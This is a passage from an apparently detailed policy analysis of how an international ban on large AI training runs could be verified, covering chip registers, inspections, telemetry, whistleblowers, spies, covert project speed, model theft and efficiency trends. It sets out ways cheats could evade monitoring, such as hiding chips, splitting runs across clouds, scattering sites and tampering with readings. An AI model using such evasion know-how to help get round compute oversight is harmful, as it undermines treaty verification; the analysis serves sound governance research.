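| 95% | 1 million | 29 days |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | about 3 months |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | nine and a half months |
| 99.995% | 1,000 | about 80 years |

Tracking 99.5% of chips might be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷, since few projects could collect every missing chip, but it would not be enough for a limit of 10²⁴, which a project could exceed with only about a thousand chips. No register is likely to be accurate to one chip in 20,000, so a regime with the lowest limit would also need other evidence.

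The worst case is also unlikely, because most missing chips would be broken, scrapped, badly recorded or in small laboratories around the world. That makes them less dangerous, although poor records could bring an honest government under suspicion, as happened to Iraq.

A state that cheated deliberately would leave more chips out of its declaration. China has about 1.8 million H100e if the median smuggling estimate is right. If it declared 94% of them, the same share that Libya declared of its mustard gas, it would hide about 107,000. The United States would be harder to check, because its five largest chip owners alone have more than 14 million H100e. Hiding 100,000 would leave out only 0.7% of that, which could easily pass for a bookkeeping error. But those chips belong to companies with auditors, shareholders and thousands of employees, so an American government would need many more people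 to keep quiet.

### Finding the chips already sold

Scher and colleagues have the most detailed public plan for locating existing chips. Owners would have to report every cluster above 16 H100e. Authorities would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from the companies that build chips into servers. Authorities would start with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips and could be used to break the ban fastest.

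| Clusters larger than | Found by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | Ways for other countries to check, besides whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Sales records, inspections, satellite images, electricity use |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, watching the black market |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, watching the black market |
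| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | Sales records, watching the black market |

Each deadline roughly matches the time a cluster of that size would need for a forbidden run. If the authorities met the deadlines, they would find each cluster around when it could first break the ban, or slightly earlier.

On the first day, officials and international monitors would go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Clusters above 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they were, while those below 1,000 would move to a manageable number of secure sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Governments might offer cheap electricity as an incentive or buy chips outright, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair for secret use.

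This timetable would be impossible without preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that before the agreement takes effect, governments will already be tracking the location of clusters above 1,000 H100e in their own countries. That seems achievable for commercial data centres, whose owners have no reason to hide them. This tracking would provide little information about a cluster that the government itself wants to hide.

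For that case, Scher and colleagues rely most on sales records. They argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. The argument is strong when the supplier is abroad, as with Iraq's growth medium and Libya's centrifuges. It is weaker for Huawei chips in China, or for Nvidia chips that the American government bought at home, because the cheating government could pressure the company that keeps the records.

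Inspectors could test a chip register by checking a random sample of its entries. If 1.5% of the listed chips were not where they should be, a sample of 200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling cannot reveal chips that were never listed, and a covert project would probably prefer to use those.

Chips that report their own position would help. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning. Another proposal would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licence. Current chips have neither feature, and many could not gain them through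 a software update. Scher and colleagues would require location tracking for chips that receive updates, but owners could decline them, and a capable government could probably defeat the tracking. These measures are therefore much more promising for future chips than for the millions already in use.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden training, without seeing trade secrets or military data. Otherwise, few states would let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, each meant to provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail.

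| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it has run | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors estimate the total computation and repeat samples of the declared work | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
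| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

In the sensor layer, as at South Africa's enrichment plant, inspectors would estimate a site's output from its power use. They would then subtract what the operator declared:

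unexplained computation = total estimated from sensors − declared computation

Inspectors would also rerun parts of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. Otherwise an operator could describe a forbidden run as harmless work that used the same amount of power.

Measurement errors would matter here as they do for plutonium. If inspectors could estimate the computation at Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100e, to within 2%, the uncertainty would equal the output of 30,000 H100e. That many could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁷. The scheme also suits a high limit better because it was designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a run at the lowest limit can be smaller than that.

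The three layers that rely on people could start almost immediately. The other three are not ready, and the scheme's designers expect cheats to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* allows five years of serious effort for this research, on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that scattered data centres can train models almost as efficiently as a single large one.

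Governments that wanted a ban sooner could use cruder methods. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips from the start. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would work with today's technology, but it could be very expensive because a shutdown would also stop chips that serve customers. So the five years are mainly the time needed to check AI use without stopping much of it.

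Some of the missing technology has done well in early tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine simple readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings show nothing about the model or its data, so a company could share them without giving away secrets. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering AI training, the use of finished models, and unrelated work such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their program correctly classified 98.2% of runs as training or not training. It needed only a few seconds of data, and taking the readings did not slow the chips.

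Determined adversaries lower the detection rate. The detection program also wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training runs, so a data centre with 10,000 permitted jobs would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors could handle that many if they had a second test, such as rerunning part of each flagged job.

A bigger limitation is that the method assumes nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machines. When a government or company monitors its own chips for a treaty, inspectors would need secure hardware to guarantee that the readings were real. The tests also used at most eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Every proposed ban permits some training, so to enforce a limit, inspectors would have to add up how much training belonged to the same model as well as recognise it.

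### Runs split between cloud companies

A developer that rents chips might split a forbidden training run into jobs that each look small enough to be legal. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with splitting a large bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule, and they propose a similar remedy. Cloud companies would record the size and speed of each large job and how much data it exchanged with other jobs, and would mark any job that might be training. A regulator would then add together a customer's jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that exchanged data while running at the same time. If the total passed the limit, someone would investigate.

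The reasoning is sound for the case Seferis and Fist consider, a limit of around 10²⁶ FLOP. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share reports with each other or a regulator. The assumption about the number of companies fails at 10²⁴ FLOP, because far more companies have enough chips. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, before its model is out of date. A developer breaking a ban could take longer.

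Their method rests on a theoretical argument, and they have not tested it on real cloud data. They acknowledge that it would fail if the pieces of a training run could work with almost no communication between them. It also offers little protection against a government that owns its chips or can order a domestic cloud company to keep quiet.

### Chips scattered over many small sites

Scattered chips that do not belong to a cloud company are the hardest to monitor. Each site can be too small for satellites to recognise and too small to need declaring. Until recently this hardly mattered, because training a large model required chips to exchange data far faster than ordinary internet connections allowed. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer and send much less data. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Rahman, which is about half the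 lowest proposed limit and a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's own draft agreement did not deal with such networks properly. The draft already prohibited them, but an inspector who found one small site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger operation. MIRI has since proposed also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would make a cheat use five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much. Rahman's full study, published a month later, gives the same number of sites but puts the extra cost at only about 50%.

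MIRI thinks a secret network would very probably be discovered, because governments would already have found most of the chips, technicians would have to visit every site, and an inspection of one site might lead to the others. A scattered network also wastes computing power, so it needs more chips than a single data centre and is harder to build with unregistered ones. The argument is persuasive for a training run at the frontier, where MIRI expects a cheat to need tens of thousands of sites, but less so near the lowest limit, where far fewer would be enough.

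Rahman's ratings of the possible countermeasures are more cautious than MIRI's summary.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

None of these measures rates as highly effective against a state. Rahman concludes that no single measure would defeat a determined government, but that together they would make monitoring possible again. That judgement may well be right, but nobody has tested the measures together. The highest-rated measure also depends on location checks that existing chips cannot perform.

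Sceptics doubt that any combination of measures will work for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across scattered sites keeps improving, frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites a stronger objection from Mueller, a critic who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computers in general.

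Mueller's objection is overstated for now. Frontier training still depends on specialised chips from a handful of factories, and scattering those chips does not change how many exist. Scattering them makes satellite images less useful and the register more important. The objection would be much stronger if ordinary computers could train dangerous models, because billions are already in use and nobody could register them all.

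If scattered training did improve, governments could require smaller clusters to be registered. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Few people would reach a limit of 16 H100e unintentionally, but a much lower limit would cover many more universities, small companies and eventually individuals. Inspectors would then have to spend more of their time on owners who were not breaking the ban.

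## Would insiders or foreign spies give a secret AI project away?

Satellites and chip registers work poorly against small, scattered sites, but the people who build and run those sites can reveal them. Insiders can also reveal things nearly invisible from outside, such as a forbidden training run in a declared facility. Defectors or spies helped expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes and Libya's nuclear programme.

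Insiders and foreign agencies can expose a secret project in several ways. A defector can leave and tell a foreign government about it, as Vladimir Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel did. A whistleblower can report the violation to inspectors or the press, as the chemist Vil Mirzayanov did. A recruited spy can stay in the job and keep reporting to a foreign agency. Foreign agencies can also intercept messages without having anyone inside, and inspectors can interview staff who never planned to talk.

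These sources differ a lot in speed. Pasechnik came forward only after many years, whereas a spy who already worked at an AI company when a ban began might report a secret project within weeks.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-documented test is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It involved about 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The United States kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and most Americans until August 1945, but not from the Soviet Union.

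When Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on an atomic bomb, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days (Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*). According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), Stalin knew about the American project long before Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945.

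Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, names four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

| Spy | Job | How American investigators found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist | Decrypted Soviet cables | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Fuchs's courier led them to him | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist | Decrypted Soviet cables | 1995 |
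| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Informants among American communists | 2019 |

Most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction. Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. Hall, who approached the Soviets in 1944 at age 19, wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb to blackmail them. Money mattered less, probably because spies risked decades in prison or execution. They supplied enough information for the Soviet Union to copy the American plutonium bomb and test it in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without their help.

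Seborer's case came to light only because a lawyer with Soviet contacts talked to a fellow communist who was an FBI informant. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes how the lawyer asked the informant for help tracing the Seborer family, who had fled to Moscow. In 1955 the lawyer wrote next to Seborer's name, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the paper. No American agency had any sign that Seborer was a spy until these conversations began in 1954.

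American officials badly misjudged how many atomic bomb secrets they had lost to spies. Their investigators were thorough, and one worked undercover as a hotel clerk for more than two years. But an internal history written in 1944 concluded that officials had prevented any substantial leak, according to *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). The leaders of a secret AI project would also have no good way to tell what their rivals knew.

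Ordinary Americans had many clues about the wartime atomic bomb project. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that investigators handled over 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people, mostly through careless talk. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the wartime censorship office asked editors in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy, but compliance was voluntary.

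The historian Alex Wellerstein considers a Cleveland newspaper story from March 1944 the worst press leak of the Manhattan Project (*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, 2013). Its author, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, named Los Alamos, identified Robert Oppenheimer as the scientist in charge and repeated rumours of huge explosions. But he could only guess at the project's purpose, and one guess was a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Censors blocked a follow-up in Time magazine, and Germany and Japan seem to have done little with the story. A rumour like this would be more useful under an AI ban, because monitors would already be looking for secret sites and could compare it with satellite images and chip sales.

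The West had no comparable source inside the Soviet biological programme before Pasechnik, probably in large part because it was not looking as hard as Moscow, which had made the bomb a priority. Moscow also had sympathisers among Western scientists. An AI ban would give rival agencies a strong reason to recruit inside AI laboratories, but no government today has the appeal that Soviet communism had for many educated people in the 1930s and 1940s.

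Using evidence from spying can also expose its source. The United States never prosecuted Hall, because he did not confess and the government did not want to reveal that it could read Soviet cables. A government that learned of a secret AI project through spying might have to choose between keeping quiet and making an accusation it could not prove.

### How long can a large group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to answer this with a formula. Each of the *N* people who know the secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

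*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

chance of exposure = 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ

Here *r* is the yearly leak rate for the whole group and e is about 2.718. Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets that came out: PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. PRISM gave the lowest value, about four in a million (4.09 × 10⁻⁶). At that rate, 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

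The FBI case gave a value 60 times higher. The table applies both rates to a secret AI project that lasts two years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 65% |

This range is too wide to be much use for prediction. Grimes wanted to show, for example, that faking the moon landings would have involved too many people to stay secret for decades. A covert training run needs fewer people and much less time.

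The data are also weak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees. If only 300 knew about the programme, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large numbers to avoid overstating the leak rate.

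Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, identifies a bias in the opposite direction, since all three secrets came out and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Hagen also argues that people often disbelieve leaks, and that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they succeed. This last objection seems the most serious for AI, because exposure a month after the model was finished might come too late.

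The original formula also gave wrong answers when the number of people who knew the secret changed over time. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* without affecting the results for a constant number. Even the corrected formula oddly caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, however many people know.

Even at the lowest leak rate, the formula gives the Soviet biological programme, with its 25,000 people, an even chance of exposure within about seven years, but it lasted about 18 years before Pasechnik defected. Few of the programme's staff officially knew its purpose, and those who talked faced severe punishment. Leak rates evidently vary a great deal between countries. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, including foreign agencies that recruit spies. These agencies may be the biggest threat to a secret state project.

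### Making it easier to talk

A treaty could try to make leaks more likely. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose secure channels for anonymous reports, legal support, job protection, and payment for information that proves correct. They also propose that governments cooperate to protect whistleblowers across borders.

The proposed payments are modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million. That is less than 2% of the cost of building a site for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so rich governments could easily afford rewards on this scale. But the money would have to come from a fund, since a cheating state is unlikely to pay a fine. An engineer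 would probably also want a safe way out of the country for their family and themselves.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could stop its staff from contacting anyone, so they suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. A nervous employee could then talk without having to seek out an inspector. Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because staff can confirm many kinds of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. Their argument is more convincing for companies than for states, and Rahman gives whistleblower programmes a low rating against states. Inspectors can also interview only the people they know about.

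Monitoring where leading researchers work could help expose a secret project. There is a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue under an AI ban, because many researchers would have stopped publishing frontier work anyway. It would be more suspicious if several dozen specialists left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone. Tracking researchers would be intrusive, though, and most who dropped out of sight would have innocent reasons.

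Rewards would also attract false reports. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and American officials used the story to argue for war in 2003. He later admitted he had made it up. Inspectors would need the right to visit sites so that they could check tips before anyone acted on them.

### Would AI researchers talk?

Top AI researchers are a fairly small group. Many of them studied together or have worked at the same few companies, so a secret project would probably have to recruit people whose friends work for its rivals. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which considers how the United States could protect a secret AI project of its own, reports that by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. It warns that it might be impossible to complete background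 checks on many of the people such a project would want. In that case, the project would have to turn away some of the best candidates or accept a higher risk of spies.

Spies have already stolen secrets from AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Google took more than a year to notice, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. A secret government project would have much tighter security than Google did. After Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, for example, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and monitored its staff for unusual behaviour.

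Strict security can make it harder to recruit talent. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, replied that the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. Ball's objection would also be weaker under a ban, because no start-up could legally offer frontier work.

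A government that controls travel and can threaten relatives has less need to please its engineers. It can also pressure citizens working abroad to spy for it, so coercion may help a state detect other countries' projects as well as hide its own.

Insiders could feel a stronger moral pull to expose a secret AI project than those in the Soviet biological programme did. Some AI researchers believe a system much more capable than people could kill everyone, including its makers. Someone who thought a secret project was about to build one would have a better reason to talk than most of the Los Alamos spies had. But the project would try not to hire such people, and many of the people it hired might believe a rival was cheating too, as Soviet biologists did.

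A spy might also steal the model. AI Frontiers points out that copying a model's weights, the numbers set by training, is trivial for someone with unrestricted access to them. The spy's government would then learn of the violation and acquire the banned model at the same time, and it might prefer to keep both secret.

### If AI does most of the work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so a secret project may need fewer people. Wasil and colleagues already listed keeping an organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers in 2024, when researchers still did most of this work themselves. If automation cut the number of people who knew a project's purpose from 1,000 to 100, the chance of exposure over two years would fall from 35% to 5% at Grimes's higher leak rate. A smaller staff would also give foreign agencies fewer people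 to recruit and let a government choose only those it trusted most.

Automation has not yet made leading companies such as Anthropic small, and the jobs easiest to automate are programming and research. A hidden site would still need builders, electricians, guards, buyers and technicians to replace broken parts.

Such workers may know little about the project, but they can reveal where it is. When the Cleveland story appeared, the army officer in charge of Los Alamos blamed local gossip and noted that the site had employed thousands of construction workers from the area. If the site existed before the ban, or the run took place in a declared facility, there might be no builders to reveal it. Automation therefore helps secrecy most when the run is small or misuses declared chips, which are also the cases where physical evidence is weakest.

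Scher and Thiergart suggest that if AI does much of the intellectual work, developers could train it to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think that a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it could be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would be most useful against a company or small state that relied on someone else's model. A government with its own model could leave out this training, unless inspectors had checked the model's behavior before the secret project began using it.

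## How far could a hidden project get before it was found?

Even if no insider talks for years, a secret project matters only if it achieves something in that time. Iraq's nuclear programme ran for ten years and made a few grams of bomb material at most, while the Soviet biological programme reached large-scale production before its first major defector. A covert AI project with few chips might stay hidden without making much progress.

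The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Plan A in July 2026, expects that a covert project would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive military advantage. That estimate depends mostly on how many chips the covert project has compared with everyone else. It is less reliable if the covert project can copy others' methods or steal their models.

### How much slower a small project would be

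In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100e when the American-Chinese deal begins in 2029, roughly ten times today's stock, and about half of it is doing AI research. Replying to readers, one of the plan's authors said that the covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100e. Its share of the research compute is therefore:

500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5%

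The group infers that the project would progress very slowly, because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments that need chips. A follow-up post to AI 2040 estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

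A project with 0.5% of the research compute has had 2.3 tenfold cuts, since log₁₀ 200 is about 2.3. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, then:

slowdown = 6ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tenfold cuts

| Hidden chips | Share of research compute | Times slower (best guess) | Times slower (using 3.5 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.5% | 60 | 18–120 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1.5% | 26 | 10–44 |
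| 3 million H100e | 3% | 15 | 7–24 |

The larger numbers of chips also come from the group's work. According to a passage quoted by a reader under the same post, a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, uses 1.5% of all chips, which would be 3 million, and reports the group's answer as "somewhere north of a decade". That fits the last row if an intelligence explosion at full speed would take about a year.

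These numbers are uncertain because the sixfold figure is a best guess about one tenfold cut, and the table extrapolates it to as many as 2.3 tenfold cuts. According to the follow-up post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Still, the group takes the underlying idea seriously enough to propose applying it to lawful companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that an intelligence explosion would be delayed by about a year if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities.

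"Slow" here also means slow compared with a world that has 200 million H100e. The project's 500,000 H100e would be nearly as many as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. The project could therefore match today's best models fairly quickly, and would slow down only when it tried to go well beyond what others had already done. A single site holding all its chips would be fifty times larger than the smallest unconcealed site that satellites can reliably find, so the owner would probably have to spread them across several sites.

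Under a halt, even a project this slow would gain a lead. Plan A instead relies on lawful companies continuing to add chips, which shrinks the hidden project's share of the total. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, objects that this adds "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use all the extra chips to race if the deal collapsed. The follow-up post suggests that someone should work out a version that limits chips instead, and concedes that it would be easier to enforce. But under that version, a project that had hidden its chips before the deal would keep its share.

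### Published methods

Comparing chip counts alone would understate how far a covert project could get, because Plan A makes all AI research public and the project could use everyone else's discoveries. If published methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after two years 500,000 hidden H100e could train as good a model as 4.5 million could have at the start.

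The AI Futures Project accounts for this by proposing to get most progress from adding chips, which do not leak, and as little as possible from better methods, which do. It would prefer that any new methods work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers: a new design might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

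This would help a lot against a project with a thousand chips but much less against one with 500,000, which could do runs of 10²⁷ FLOP and benefit from nearly everything that works at that size. The follow-up post also lists how to steer research towards such methods as an unsolved question.

Some of Plan A's critics worry more about a different way of learning that hardly needs scale. Human brains suggest that one might exist. A reader of the follow-up post pointed out that, on one common estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of a single H100. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain's, a hidden project with 1.5 million chips would have far more computing power than it needed. Nobody knows how to do this, and estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously. But the risk is hard to dismiss, because a ban on large training runs would push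 researchers towards this kind of work.

### Stolen models

A project that steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it and, if its developers want to improve it, to continue its training.

In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China's reasons for stealing AI used to be limited but are growing. The leading models now give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A ban would strengthen this motive, because the best models when it took effect would probably be ones that no outsider had used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models and that the one from November is markedly more capable than its best public model.

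Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it, data centres would protect against this by having outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search everyone who came in or left. In the scenario, companies also stop building larger models until governments are confident that these defences work, which happens in January 2030. The follow-up post says that the exact date matters little, but that the plan partly depends on governments eventually being able to agree on whether theft is possible. Such an agreement would be hard for two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

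A project can also copy part of a model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Defences against theft don't prevent this, because anyone who can use the model can collect its answers. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an American study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, found that the Chinese military is already buying models distilled from American ones. The AI Futures Project has proposed limits on how much a project could gain this way but is looking for better ones.

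Copying is worth more under Plan A than under a halt, where the best available model stays the same. If lawful models keep improving under Plan A, a thief can steal a better one every year.

### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and the faster they do, the sooner chip counts stop being a useful guide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure this progress. The first, which matters most to monitors of a ban, is how much less computation each new model needs to match an older one. The second is how much better models get with the same computation.

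The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates. One from Epoch AI has the requirement halving every eight months, which is slightly less than threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get about threefold, and Dario Amodei's 2025 figure is about fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach and colleagues derived theirs from the prices of using models.

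Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster's review of the evidence, settles on 6.3-fold a year. It finds that the requirement falls about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on general tests such as predicting text, but more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. A covert project would probably care most about coding, since hacking and automated AI research depend on it.

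MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls 60-fold each year, or halves every two months. For each level, it fits a trend to only the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. It then averages the trends using subjective weights. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version thought that 60 was too high, for several reasons, but that 3 was too low.

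Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI's article measures catching up with abilities that some model already has, and a developer who is catching up can distil the better model. A covert project trying to match the lawful frontier could do the same, so the high estimates are relevant to it, but they are much less relevant to a project trying to pass the frontier during a halt.

The price of using a finished model is separate from these figures and, by most estimates, has fallen faster than the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares this to a $50,000 car costing $296 two years later. Part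 of the drop reflects cheaper chips, which would not help a project limited to the chips it had hidden. But to the extent that it comes from models needing less computation to run, a hidden site could run more copies each year.

### What this does to a hidden project

Suppose that a run needs 100,000 H100e today and that the requirement falls threefold each year:

chips needed after *t* years = 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

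After two years, training the same model in the same time takes about 11,000 H100e. In a similar example from Scher and Thiergart, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The table also shows the faster rates.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
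| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 410 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

At the threefold rate, after just over two years the run drops below the 10,000 H100e that satellites can reliably find, and after eight years it reaches MIRI's registration limit of 16 H100e. At the tenfold rate, it reaches those thresholds after one year and just under four years. The last column mainly shows that a 60-fold fall can't continue for long, since a single chip would soon be able to train a frontier model in a few months.

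A ban that stopped training runs from growing might sharply slow the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design that current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so much of what looks like steady progress in methods may have come from growing budgets. In that case, small covert projects would have gained less from past progress than the averages suggest.

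There are two reasons against relying on this. First, Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods every few months, at close to the scale they already use. If so, most of the gains they measure are real at that scale. Second, AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and Scher and Thiergart expect that this could make methods improve faster than they have so far.

A statement from Anthropic is more direct evidence that the compute requirement has already fallen. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often much less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a weaker model from the year before, is at least five times as high. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped these Claude models. At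 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in nine and a half months.

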